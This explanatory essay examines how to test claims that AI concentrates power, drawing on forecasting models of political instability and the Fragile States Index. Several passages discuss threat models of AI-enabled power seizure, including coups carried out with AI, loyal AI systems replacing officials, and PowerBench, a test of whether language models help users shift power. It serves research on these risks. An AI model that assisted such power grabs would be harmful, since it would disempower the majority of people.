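# Falsifiable indicators for tracking concentration of power through AI

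## What an indicator must do to test a claim about AI and power

Power is an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. Power becomes more concentrated when it shifts towards fewer actors, but it can also spread to more. Some researchers expect a few companies or governments to end up with most of the power that artificial intelligence (AI) confers, while others expect AI to spread power much as personal computers spread computing. An indicator is an observable quantity recorded by a fixed rule, such as a market share, a count of companies or an expert rating. Indicators can help settle this disagreement if each side says in advance which readings would count against its view.

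### Two expectations and one set of facts

Arguments that AI concentrates power often start from cost. *All Watched Over* (2026), a computer-science post on the blog Windows on Theory, contrasts the 1970s, when computers got smaller and spread, with the present, when AI systems are growing and sit in ever larger data centres.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) adds an economic mechanism. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy, because the relevant knowledge is held by people on the spot. AI can turn much of that knowledge into data and process more of it than any head office could, which weakens the reason for leaving decisions to local managers. In the paper's model of a headquarters and two managers, once local knowledge can be transferred, central ownership creates more value whenever λ > 1 + 3α. Here λ is the factor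 by which the yield from effort rises when one owner directs both sites' assets, and α is the fraction of the yield that a manager could achieve without headquarters. If α is 0.2, a coordination gain of more than 60% is enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers, though they also discuss forces that favour decentralisation.

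By contrast, *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC* (Ahn, 2026) compares today's AI to the mainframe era. Phones and laptops increasingly carry chips that can run AI models, small models are improving, and Ahn expects much everyday AI to move onto personal devices. In this account, a few centres still train the core models.

People who think AI is spreading power and people who think it is concentrating power can cite the same events. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled a model called Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights, the trained numbers that let any organisation with enough hardware run and modify a model. This seems to spread power, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, interviewed in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), pointed out that an open release also lets a company short of chips reach users through other firms'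 computers, so the owners of large data centres may gain as well. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) can also be used to support either view. Its estimate that open models lag closed ones by about four months can be cited as evidence that power is spreading, and its September ranking, with closed models in the top four places and open models in the next four, as evidence that power is concentrating.

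*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) tracks concentration in the business ties among AI companies from December 2022 to June 2026. Both the number of actors and concentration rose over the period, which suggests that activity among the largest companies grew faster than activity among smaller ones. Both sides of the debate over whether AI concentrates power can cite this result, one for the growth in actors and the other for the rise in concentration.

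### What would count as extreme concentration

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, a 2026 essay, give a definition that other researchers have begun to cite. One example is *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how far language models help users who want to shift power. Stead and Hobbs reserve the term for a scenario with three parts:

- **Acquisition:** AI enables one actor or a small group to gain great power, which may be economic, political, military or epistemic (control over what people know and believe).
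- **Disempowerment:** the actor's power is sufficient to "severely disempower a majority of people", and the actor uses it that way.
- **Entrenchment:** the new order reinforces itself, and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

The acquisition of an AI advantage can be detected early. An actor can gain an edge through better models, more hardware, or a special ability to exploit AI that others also have. Hardware is the easiest to count. Stead and Hobbs put NVIDIA's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026. They also estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These figures don't show whether concentration is rising, because a share of 83% could have risen from 70% or fallen from 95%.

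Disempowerment becomes visible roughly as it happens, for example when wages fall as a share of national income, a government uses AI surveillance to suppress the opposition, or a small group stages a coup with AI instead of soldiers.

Entrenchment comes last and is the hardest to establish. Stead and Hobbs list several routes to it, including rulers no longer needing generals or officials because loyal AI systems carry out their orders, and citizens' labour and military service losing their bargaining value. Observers can track these conditions, for instance by counting how many of an army's functions still need people, but that does not show whether the resulting order is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a failure to recover within a finite period does not prove that recovery is impossible, so a dictatorship that has lasted fifty years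 may still fall.

### Leading indicators need a target

Economists have long sorted indicators by timing. The reference article *Lagging, Leading, And Coincident Indicators* describes three indexes of the American economy from the Conference Board, a business-membership organisation. The leading index generally turns before a recession starts or ends, the coincident index turns along with the economy, and the lagging index turns afterwards. According to the Conference Board's *How Are Business Cycles Measured?*, the leading index is meant to predict the coincident one.

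An indicator can be called leading only in relation to an outcome that someone else measures separately. An analyst who calls the three cloud companies' share of computing capacity a leading indicator of disempowerment needs a separate record of disempowerment and some evidence that the share tends to move first. Without these, the analyst is guessing about causes.

The Conference Board's indexes are also composites, which are single scores made by weighting and combining several indicators. A composite is easier to read than a dozen separate series, but the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that publishes many composites, warns that users often misinterpret them because they cannot see how the producers built them. The choice of weights can determine whether a composite rises or falls. Suppose that concentration in chips rises by 10 points on some scale while concentration in AI models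 falls by 10. From these same changes, a composite with equal weights stays flat, one with 70% of the weight on chips rises by 4 points, and one with 70% on models falls by 4.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer, and valid if it captures the idea it is supposed to capture. If two experts independently score a country's courts and agree, their rating is reliable, but it is still invalid if they share a mistaken view of that country.

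A measure of market concentration can be calculated carefully and repeatably and still be the wrong test of a particular claim. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, cites research showing that national concentration in American product markets rose between 1990 and 2014 while local concentration fell. The local figure is the better guide to how many shops a customer can choose from, and the national one to how many firms can lobby a government. The paper also cites Carl Shapiro's argument that concentration alone is a poor guide to market power, since a firm may win share by being more efficient.

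The same question applies to the supply-chain data. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* computes its shares from ties between companies, whereas analysts normally compute such measures from market strength. A company with many small partnerships may therefore look more important in that network than one with a single indispensable contract. *PowerBench* is explicitly narrower still. It measures how much a model helps a user who seeks to shift power, not whether power becomes more concentrated.

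### A claim that rules something out

A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some observation that someone could make. The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who contrasted Einstein with Freud. Einstein's theory implied that the sun bends passing light by a certain amount, and measurements in 1919 could have shown otherwise. Popper could imagine no human behaviour that would contradict psychoanalysis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he regarded the theory's ability to explain everything as a weakness.

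Compare two claims about AI:

1. "AI will strengthen those who already hold power, whether it spreads widely or stays in a few hands."
2. "At the end of 2028 Amazon, Microsoft and Google will together control a larger share of the world's AI computing capacity than they did in the first quarter of 2026."

No pattern of adoption could disprove the first claim. The second would be false if the share held steady or fell, so someone who expects diffusion could bet against it.

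Many public claims lean towards the first type. *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) discusses two industry letters of July 2026. One, whose first backers included NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta, called for wider use of downloadable models. The other, organised by employees of leading AI companies, called for an international effort to slow the most advanced development. Scott reads the first as a way to embed corporate AI throughout society and the second as a way to make a small circle of companies indispensable to regulators. Scott may well be right about both. But if openness and restriction both lead to corporate control, the reader needs to know what a world without that control would look like, and a policy letter cannot supply that evidence.

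The second claim also has a weakness, because it tests "AI concentrates power" only to the extent that computing capacity represents power. If the share fell because two governments had built enormous data centres, a believer in concentration could fairly object that power had merely changed hands. Believers should raise that objection before the result is known. Popper complained that Marxists rescued failed predictions by adding assumptions until the theory fitted the facts. He also accepted that one contrary observation seldom settles a matter in practice, because observations contain errors, so a workable prediction needs a margin for error as well as a date.

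### Measurements that contain their own conclusion

A claim can sound testable but be impossible to disprove because the measurement assumes the conclusion. Circular definitions are the clearest example. Stead and Hobbs define their scenario as one in which AI enables the concentration. This works for their purpose of identifying a kind of risk, but people can't use the definition to test whether AI causes concentration, because it excludes seizures of power without AI. Nor can they use it to test whether extreme concentration disempowers the majority, since that is also true by definition. A tester has to record changes in power without reference to AI, then check separately whether they are larger or faster where AI is used more heavily.

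A biased selection of indicators also misleads, even when the numbers are accurate. A few firms dominate chips, advanced semiconductor plants and cloud computing, so indicators drawn only from these areas will show high concentration almost whatever happens elsewhere. Tracking only downloadable models, new start-ups and phones with AI chips will show diffusion just as reliably. A fair set includes measures that each side expects to support its view over the other's. It also needs to help rule out other explanations of the same facts. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies that found concentration rising across industries before transformative AI arrived, so a further rise would fit their theory and the continuation of that trend equally well.

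An indicator needs a threshold set before anyone looks at the data. As Popper put it, "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* describes the AI supply chain as highly concentrated across its metrics. Hardware is the most concentrated part of the network, with a score equal to that of about 18 companies of equal size. A sceptic could reply that an industry with 18 equal companies would be competitive. Neither reading can be refuted, because no one set beforehand the score at which the chain would count as concentrated.

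### Keeping score with 100 countries and 4 events

Once forecasters have committed to their predictions, someone has to score them. In an invented example, forecasters watch 100 countries for a year, and democracy breaks down in 4 of them. The base rate, which is how often the event happens across all the countries, is therefore 4%. A model ranks the countries by risk and raises an alarm for the top ten.

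| | Breakdown | No breakdown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 3 hits | 7 false alarms | 10 |
| No alarm | 1 miss | 89 | 90 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

Precision is the share of alarms that come true, here 30%. Although that is low, a country on the list was 7.5 times as likely to break down as one drawn at random. Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because the model was right about 92 countries and a forecaster who never raised an alarm would have been right about 96.

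The AUC (area under the curve) measures the quality of the whole ranking, not just the top ten. It is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen country with a breakdown above a randomly chosen country without one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose the four countries with breakdowns ranked 1st, 4th, 8th and 30th. Pairing each with the 96 other countries gives 384 pairs. The model ordered 33 of these wrongly: none for the country in 1st place, 2 for the 4th, 5 for the 8th and 26 for the 30th. The AUC is therefore 351 divided by 384, or 0.91, even though seven of the ten flagged countries were false alarms. To catch all four breakdowns, the model would have had to flag 30 countries, and precision would have dropped to 13%.

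The Brier score, unlike the other two measures, penalises a forecaster for exaggerating. It is the mean squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Suppose the model gives each of its ten flagged countries a 30% chance and each of the others 1%. An alarmist uses the same ranking but gives them 90% and 10%.

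| Forecast | AUC of the ranking | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every country | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 4% for every country | 0.50 | 0.038 |
| Model: 30% or 1% | 0.91 | 0.031 |
| Alarmist: 90% or 10% | 0.91 | 0.074 |

With rare events, even a poor forecaster gets a small Brier score, so the score means little unless it is compared with the score from always forecasting the base rate. The model's score is about a fifth better than that baseline, a modest margin for an AUC of 0.91. The alarmist forecaster ranks countries as well as the model does, but its score is about twice as bad as the baseline.

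With only four events, a small change in one country's rank can also change precision a lot. If the country ranked 8th had ranked 11th, precision would have fallen from 30% to 20%, while the AUC would have fallen only from 0.914 to 0.906. Scores also overstate how well a model predicts when they come from the same data used to choose its indicators, so forecasters prefer an out-of-sample test, which uses data that played no part in building the model.

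No case of extreme AI-driven power concentration has occurred yet, so the table's column for such cases would be empty. State failure and democratic breakdown, by contrast, have happened often enough for forecasters to build a track record. Sienicki and Sienicki face the same lack of cases with human extinction, and they propose studying observable intermediate steps and recording both false alarms and missed detections.

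## The Political Instability Task Force model: indicators chosen by forecast accuracy

In 1994 the US government set up the State Failure Task Force, whose researchers looked for measurable conditions that come before a state collapses. It later became the Political Instability Task Force, with funding from the Central Intelligence Agency. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) presents its best-known model. The task force tried dozens of variables, kept the few that best separated countries heading for a crisis from countries that stayed calm, and set their weights by regression rather than weighting them equally, as some rankings of fragile states do.

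### What counted as instability

Goldstone and colleagues wanted one model for several kinds of breakdown. They counted civil wars that killed at least 1,000 people in total and at least 100 a year, genocides and mass killings of political opponents, and "adverse regime changes", which are mostly sudden moves from democracy towards authoritarian rule. They usually identified these changes by a fall of six or more points within three years on the Polity scale, which rates political institutions from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). Collapses of central authority, as in Somalia in the early 1990s, and radical revolutions, as in Iran in 1979, also counted as adverse regime changes, but peaceful transitions to democracy did not.

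Because crises tend to overlap, the researchers merged events in the same country that came less than five years apart. This left 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003, about half of which combined several kinds of crisis. The period contains roughly 7,500 country-years (one country in one year), so the base rate was 1.9%.

### Three stable countries for every crisis

The task force borrowed the case-control method from medicine. Researchers who study a rare cancer seldom follow a whole population and wait. They compare patients with similar people who don't have the disease and look for differences in their pasts. Goldstone and colleagues did the same with countries:

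1. They dropped 24 of the 141 episodes, mostly in newly independent countries, for lack of reliable data from two years earlier. That left 117 onsets.
2. For each onset they drew at random three countries from the same region that were stable at the time, which gave 351 controls.
3. They compared all four countries on data from two years before the onset.
4. They drew two more sets of controls and tested every candidate model on all three sets.

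If a country in sub-Saharan Africa fell into crisis in 1969, for example, its three controls were African countries that had been free of instability from at least 1965 to 1971, and the data for all four came from 1967. Without this matching, the controls would have included many rich countries in Europe and North America, and the model would mostly have captured differences between Africa and Europe.

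With this method, researchers can estimate how strongly a risk factor goes with instability from a small sample, because leaving out stable countries at random does not change the odds ratio. Suppose that among countries that had a crisis, *a* had the risk factor and *b* did not, while among stable countries *c* had it and *d* did not. The odds ratio is (*a*/*b*) ÷ (*c*/*d*). Keeping only a random tenth of the stable countries shrinks *c* and *d* in the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same.

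Matched sampling inflates the probability of a crisis. In the matched samples, 87% of the country-years in the model's top tenth for risk led to a crisis, but a quarter of the sample consisted of crises by design. There were about 52 stable country-years for each onset in the real world and only 3 in the sample, so stable cases were underrepresented by a factor of about 17. Correcting for this reduces 87% to roughly 28%. Goldstone and colleagues made a correction of this kind before they used the model to forecast.

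The method may not have been necessary. *Making useful conflict predictions* (Kennedy, 2015) compared it with several alternatives, including some from machine learning, and found no measurable advantage in prediction. The method's main benefit is to reduce data collection, but the data for most countries already exist.

### The four variables that survived

Many variables have a statistically significant association with civil conflict, so significance was a poor filter. Goldstone and colleagues instead tested whether each variable helped to separate onsets from controls. For each model, they ranked all the country-years by risk and set the cut-off where the model misclassified the same percentage of onsets as of controls. They discarded any variable that made no appreciable difference to this sorting, even if it was significant, which left four variables.

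| Variable | Comparison | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Regime type | Partial democracy with factionalism against full autocracy | 36.9 (13.5 to 101) |
| Conflict nearby | Four or more neighbours with major civil or ethnic conflict against fewer | 22.0 (3.4 to 142) |
| Infant mortality | A country at the 75th percentile against one at the 25th | 6.6 (2.9 to 14.9) |
| State-led discrimination | Against at least one minority, or none | 1.9 (1.1 to 3.5) |

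A crisis can still be unlikely when the odds ratio is 37. If a full autocracy had a 0.3% chance of one, an otherwise identical partial democracy with factionalism would have a chance of about 10%. The intervals are also wide. Only 11 of the 117 onsets happened in countries with four or more neighbours in conflict, so the interval for that variable runs from 3 to 142.

Regime type contributed most to the model's forecast accuracy. Goldstone and colleagues classified regimes using two components of the Polity data, which measure how openly a country chooses its chief executive and how competitive its political participation is. The five types are full autocracy, partial autocracy, partial democracy with factionalism, partial democracy without factionalism, and full democracy. Factionalism means a sharply polarised, winner-takes-all contest between blocs, as in Thailand before the 2006 military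 coup.

Adding income per head, economic growth, inflation, income inequality, the share of young people, fuel exports, ethnic diversity, corruption or mountainous terrain did not improve the model. These factors may still be relevant. Poor countries tend to have high infant mortality, so income adds little once infant mortality is in the model. Terrain may explain why one country has more wars than another over a century, but it doesn't change from year to year, so it can't show when a war is coming.

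Goldstone and colleagues also compared their variables with those in James Fearon and David Laitin's well-known 2003 study of civil war, which include income, population, terrain and oil. On the same cases, the Fearon and Laitin variables correctly classified about 71% of onsets and 71% of controls, while the task force's four variables correctly classified 82% of each. Neural networks, which can fit far more complicated patterns, did not do substantially better than the simple regression. With data from four years before onset instead of two, accuracy fell only to about 75%.

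### The test on 1995 to 2004

Classifying matched samples is easier than forecasting for every country, because the controls had to be stable for years before and after the sampled year, which removed the borderline cases that a forecaster has to judge. Goldstone and colleagues therefore imagined an analyst who had the model in 1994. For each year from 1995 to 2004, they re-estimated the weights using only earlier data and ranked every eligible country by risk, based on its indicator values from two years before. They excluded countries with fewer than 500,000 people, those already in a crisis and those less than two years old.

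| | Crisis two years later | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth of risk scores | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| Other four fifths | 3 | 992 | 995 |
| Total | 21 | 1,225 | 1,246 |

The top fifth contained 18 of the 21 onsets, or 86%. Of its 251 warnings, those 18 (about 7%) were correct and the rest were false alarms, against a base rate of 1.7%. A country in the top fifth was about four times as likely to have a crisis as the average country and 24 times as likely as a country outside it. In a typical year the top fifth would have held about 25 countries, of which one or two went on to have a crisis.

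A shorter list would have produced fewer false alarms for each crisis it caught. The top tenth of countries included 14 of the onsets, a precision of about 11%. Extending the list to the top fifth caught four more but added about 120 false alarms.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what people do with a warning. Kennedy calculated that the task force's cut-off makes sense only if intervening costs about 7.7% as much as failing to intervene when a state is going to fail. The table gives a similar figure. A government that acted on all 251 warnings and prevented all 18 crises would have come out ahead only if each intervention cost less than 7.2% of the damage from a crisis. If only half of the interventions worked, the limit would be 3.6%. A list like this can justify closer reporting, contingency plans or an extra diplomat, but not sanctions or troops.

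Goldstone and colleagues called this an out-of-sample test, but that was true only of the weights, because they had picked the four variables using data that ran to 2003. Of the 21 onsets, 17 were already in their data when they built the model. The other four were added in a later update, and the model put three of them in the top fifth. Three out of four is encouraging, but it is a much smaller success than 18 out of 21.

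### Does factionalism already contain the violence?

Vreeland (2008), in *The effect of political regime on civil war*, raised a more basic problem. Earlier research had found that countries in the middle of the Polity scale were more prone to civil war than full democracies or full dictatorships. Vreeland pointed out that some components of the scale have a "factional" category, which the coding rules described as political competition that is "intense, hostile, and frequently violent" and that may extend to civil war itself. When Vreeland removed these components, the link between middling regimes and civil war disappeared. On this view, the earlier research had shown only that political violence goes with civil war. The objection also applies to the task force's model, because its strongest predictor relies on the factional category.

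Goldstone and colleagues responded by testing whether factionalism merely stood in for violence. If it did, its effect should shrink once the model also included direct measures of violence. They added measures of civil violence and protest from a separate dataset, and neither the odds ratios for regime type nor the model's overall accuracy changed significantly. They concluded that the factionalism variable captures a polarised relationship among political elites.

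This is a good reply, but it works only to the extent that the added measures record the same trouble Polity's coders noticed. A coder who reads that rival parties are arming their supporters may mark the country as factional before riot counts rise. This hardly affects forecasting, since a sign of trouble that appears two years early is useful whatever it consists of. But it could seriously weaken the paper's larger conclusion that political institutions predict instability better than economic conditions do, because part of what the paper counts as an institution may be early conflict.

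Polity also helps to define the outcome. Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*, note that a move towards democracy never counts as an adverse regime change. They argue that this does not distort a model's forecasting record if the coders set the predictors before the forecast, but may distort conclusions about causes. Because the scale also has a floor, a country at −7 cannot fall six points, so a full autocracy can have an adverse regime change only through collapse, revolution or break-up. This probably explains part of the model's odds ratio of 157 for adverse regime changes in factional partial democracies, because the comparison group is full autocracies.

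Later work on Polity has made the overlap harder to rule out. Monty Marshall, one of the researchers behind the 2010 model, also runs the Polity project. In *Societal-System Analytics and the Problem of Factionalism in Emerging (and Declining) Democracies*, Marshall and Cole report that nearly two-thirds of the recorded periods of factionalism led to instability. But their definition of factionalism includes a code for periods when central authority has totally or almost totally collapsed, which the task force also counts as an instability event, so some of those periods must have led to instability by definition. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Research and Development* page also says that, after factionalism had emerged as the strongest predictor, its staff used more detailed records to re-examine every country with an episode of factionalism since 1946. People who recode a predictor when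 they already know which countries collapsed may find warning signs that they would have missed at the time.

The United States is a recent example. In 2016 the Center for Systemic Peace changed its coding of American political competition to factional, which put the country at high risk according to the task force's model. The center lists an attempted coup on 6 January 2021 and a successful one on 20 January 2025, and it counts an eight-point fall in the Polity score as an adverse regime change. Because the same organisation coded both the warning and the event, a sceptic can reasonably ask for an independent record of the outcome before calling this a successful forecast.

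### What happened after 2004

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, tested the model on other periods. The model's predictive power varied widely over time. It peaked in 1995–2004, the decade Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test, and the model performed relatively poorly afterwards.

Bowlsby and colleagues found that the decline in accuracy was not simply due to the Arab uprisings of the early 2010s. The uprisings could have lowered the model's score by chance, because they spread through autocracies, which the model generally rates as safe, and with only about two onsets a year, a few surprises can greatly change the score for a decade.

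Overfitting probably contributed to the model's lower accuracy after its peak decade. A model overfits when its builders try many variables and keep those that happened to fit past data, and the task force chose its variables partly with data from that decade. But the model also did worse in earlier periods, whose data the researchers had used to build it, and overfitting alone would not explain that. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the drivers of instability change over time. If so, a model can describe one period correctly and still fail in the next.

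They found similar problems in two other forecasting efforts. One is a 2017 model of nonviolent uprisings by Erica Chenoweth, who also worked on the re-test, and Jay Ulfelder, who worked on the task force's model. The other is *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050*, published in 2013 by Håvard Hegre and colleagues, which simulates conflict in each country decades ahead. It scored very well in its original test on 2007–2009, with an AUC of 0.937. With an alarm threshold of 30%, it caught 79% of conflicts and raised false alarms in 8.5% of peaceful cases.

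Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk (2021), in *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?*, later compared that model's predictions with what happened from 2010 to 2018 and assessed it more favorably. They judged the predictions reasonably accurate, though worse for minor conflicts than for major ones, and acknowledged that the model had missed some broad regional shifts. The two assessments differ less than they seem to. The conflict model forecasts whether a country will be at war, and many wars last for years, so much of its accuracy comes from countries that were already fighting. The task force's model excludes those countries and forecasts only new crises, which is much harder. Both models performed poorly when conflict shifted to new places.

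The decline also affects what a successful forecast can prove. Goldstone and colleagues acknowledged that prediction is not explanation, but they took their results as a reason for scholars to turn from the economic to the institutional causes of instability. By the same reasoning, the poor results after 2004 would be evidence against institutional causes. Bowlsby and colleagues advise caution about both conclusions, since a forecast can fail because its theory was wrong or because the world changed. To tell which happened, a forecaster has to keep testing the model on new periods, and should report the bad decades along with the good one.

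### A simpler successor

Baillie and colleagues set out to build a model with more reliable forecasts. They used data on 176 countries and 109 crises from 1976 to 2017, a base rate of 2.0%, and added predictors one at a time until the forecasts stopped improving significantly. The resulting model uses regime type, infant mortality and the number of years since the last crisis.

The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. The curve shows how precision changes as a forecaster lowers the threshold to catch more crises, and the area under it is roughly the average precision. Random guessing scores about the base rate, so when crises are rare, a weak forecaster is less likely to get a high AUPRC than a high AUC.

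| Model | 1975–1999 | 2000–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis within one year | 0.108 | 0.078 |
| Crisis within two years | 0.115 | 0.084 |

Baillie and colleagues chose the predictors using only the earlier period, so the scores for the later period are out-of-sample. The one-year model scored 0.078, about four times the score expected by chance if the base rate of 2.0% also held in those years. The two-year model scored slightly higher, but the score expected by chance is also higher, because a two-year window is more likely to contain a crisis. In two of their worked examples, a model with no predictors gives a 5% chance of a crisis within two years.

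They took the later scores as evidence against overfitting, because both fell within the 95% intervals calculated from the earlier period. That test was lenient, since the interval for the one-year model ran from 0.04 to 0.18 and the model would have passed even after losing more than half of its original score. The model also tended to predict too many crises among the countries it rated as most at risk, possibly because instability had been declining since the late 1960s.

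Using more variables did not improve the forecasts. Baillie and colleagues also tried lasso regression, which starts with many predictors and shrinks the weights of the weak ones to zero. On 2000–2015 it scored 0.038 for the one-year forecast and tied at 0.084 for the two-year forecast. It kept 11 predictors on average, but the set differed on each run, which suggests that many of the variables in this field can substitute for one another.

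A small model is also easier to explain. In 2002 the two-year model gave the Central African Republic a 30% chance of a crisis, with an interval from 20% to 43%, and a crisis followed in 2003. When Baillie and colleagues changed only the regime type, from factional to full democracy, the estimate fell to 3%, though with less certainty because few countries in the data combined full democracy with the republic's other characteristics. For Côte d'Ivoire in 2000 the estimate was 10%, and infant mortality accounted for nearly all of it.

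The three predictors were chosen partly because their data were public and regularly updated. The 2010 model could no longer produce current forecasts, because nobody had updated its measure of state-led discrimination since 2009. But regime type depends on Polity, and the Center for Systemic Peace lost its US government funding in February 2020, after a task force consultant had developed an algorithm to code the scores automatically. The center then embargoed further updates, and its public Polity dataset stops at 2018.

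## The Fragile States Index: indicators chosen by judgement and added up

The Political Instability Task Force used past crises to choose and weight the variables in its model. The Fund for Peace, an American non-profit that works on conflict prevention, relies on judgement instead for its *Fragile States Index*. The Fund scores 178 countries on twelve indicators and adds up the scores. Its published method does not use past state failures to set the weights. Turner, Haken and colleagues (2025) wrote the latest edition, *Fragile States Index Annual Report 2024*. Earlier editions were called the Failed States Index.

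The index grew out of a fieldwork framework called CAST, which helps people in conflict zones work out what is driving the violence. Pauline Baker, then at Georgetown University, worked on it with the US Army Peacekeeping Institute in the 1990s. In 2004 researchers at the Fund for Peace asked whether the same framework could rank whole countries. The Fund acknowledges that it had a method before it defined what to measure, whereas most index builders do the reverse.

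### How a country gets its score

| Group | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Cohesion | Security apparatus; factionalised elites; group grievance |
| Economic | Economic decline; uneven development; human flight and brain drain |
| Political | State legitimacy; public services; human rights and rule of law |
| Social | Demographic pressures; refugees and internally displaced people |
| Cross-cutting | External intervention |

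Each indicator runs from 0 (most stable) to 10 (least stable). The Fund for Peace draws on three streams of data:

1. **Content analysis.** Analysts split each indicator into sub-indicators and write hundreds of Boolean searches for each one, which are queries that join terms with "and", "or" and "not". Software runs these through 45 to 50 million articles and reports a year. The more prominent an issue is in the coverage of a country, the more it affects the provisional score.
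2. **Statistics.** Analysts rescale figures from bodies such as the United Nations and the World Bank, and combine the trends with the provisional scores.
3. **Qualitative review.** A separate team compares each country's year with the one before. The team looks for recent changes that slow-moving statistics miss and for false signals in the media searches.

The Fund for Peace then combines the three streams using rules designed to draw on the strengths of each and to use each stream to check the others for gaps and biases. Finally, a panel checks that scores across the whole index are in proportion from country to country. A country's total is the unweighted sum of its twelve scores, so it runs from 0 to 120. The index labels countries "Alert" at 90 or more, "Warning" from 60 to 89.9, "Stable" from 30 to 59.9, and "Sustainable" below 30.

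The media searches cover English-language sources, so a country that few foreign reporters visit and whose own press is censored may look calmer than it is. The Fund's filters correct for false positives and for journalists all chasing the same story, but they can't make up for missing coverage. The Fund for Peace's *Does the public have access to the data in this index?* explains that outsiders can't replicate the content analysis because the search terms and algorithm are proprietary.

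The Fund for Peace says in *What do the colors and categories in the index and on the map signify?* that the index's ratings "do not necessarily forecast when states may experience violence or collapse" and instead measure vulnerability to these events. Yet it also promotes the index as a way of giving policymakers early warning of conflict. Both statements can be true if vulnerable countries suffer more crises than others, even though nobody can say when those crises will happen. But the claim that vulnerable countries suffer more crises is itself a prediction that could fail.

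### Two countries with 72 points each

Adding up scores lets a good result on one indicator cancel a bad result on another. For example, two invented countries could both total 72. Country A scores 6 on all twelve indicators. Country B scores 9 on the six cohesion and political indicators and 3 on the other six, so it has bitter factions and a hated government but a sound economy and few refugees.

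| Method | Country A | Country B | More fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 72 | 72 | Tie |
| Arithmetic mean | 6.0 | 6.0 | Tie |
| Geometric mean | 6.0 | 5.2 | A |
| Worst score | 6 | 9 | B |

The geometric mean is the twelfth root of the product of the twelve scores, and it is never higher than the arithmetic mean. Index builders often choose it to penalise uneven performance, but that works only when high scores are good. On the Fund's scale high scores are bad, so the geometric mean makes the uneven country look safer. Subtracting each score from 10, so that it measures strength, reverses the result. Country A has a geometric mean of 4.0 on the converted scores and Country B has 2.6, so B is the weaker state.

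The right method depends on how states fail. The arithmetic mean is reasonable if a sound economy can make up for hostile factions, but the worst score is a better guide if one collapsed institution can bring down the rest.

Weights matter as much as the method of combining the indicators. The Fund for Peace doubts that its twelve indicators are equally important everywhere, but it considers any other weighting a subjective judgement and leaves the choice to users. Its myFSI tool lets them multiply an indicator's weight by up to five or set it to zero. If a user gives weight 5 to country B's six bad indicators and weight 1 to the others, B's total, rescaled to 120 points, rises from 72 to 96, in the "Alert" category. With the weights reversed, it falls to 48, in the "Stable" category. Country A stays at 72 in both cases.

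### The Handbook's ten steps

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written jointly with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a standard guide to building such indices. It sets out ten steps:

1. Define the concept and its parts.
2. Select indicators for their soundness, coverage and relevance.
3. Fill in missing data, and estimate how reliable the filled-in values are.
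4. Study how the indicators move together.
5. Put them on a common scale.
6. Choose weights and a method of combining that fit the concept.
7. Vary these choices and see how far the scores and ranks move.
8. Break the total down again to find what drives it.
9. Compare the index with other measures.
10. Present the results clearly and accurately.

The Fragile States Index does well on the eighth step because anyone can download the scores for all twelve indicators. It does less well on the sixth, seventh and ninth.

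The Handbook treats equal weights as a choice rather than a neutral default, and one that can hide the lack of a theory about what matters. Weighting indicators equally also gives groups of indicators unequal weights. Cohesion has three indicators and so makes up 25% of the total, while external intervention makes up 8%. The index may also count one event several times. A civil war, for example, is likely to raise the scores for security, refugees, human flight, economic decline and public services, so it may be counted five times. The Handbook cautions against cutting weights just because two indicators are correlated, since they may capture different things, but it asks the builder to consider the problem and explain the decision.

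The Fund's account of its method includes no uncertainty analysis, and the scores can look more precise than they are. The Fund for Peace's *Why does the same country have different scores?* includes an example in which Austria's 2015 raw score for refugees is 1.99437482787231. Small differences separate many ranks. *The Failed States Index Rankings 2013* puts the nine countries from joint 81st to 89th place within 1.4 points of one another. Suppose that each of a country's twelve scores could be wrong by up to half a point in either direction, at random. The error in the total would then have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the error in the gap between two countries would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A true gap of 1.4 points would come out reversed about one time in six.

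Two outside researchers, Lars Carlsen and Rainer Bruggemann, did some of this work in 2012. They applied partial order theory, which ranks one country above another only if the first scores at least as badly on every indicator. By that rule, neither of the invented countries above outranks the other. According to their abstract, which the Fund for Peace reproduces in a list of studies of the index, human flight was the most important of the twelve indicators.

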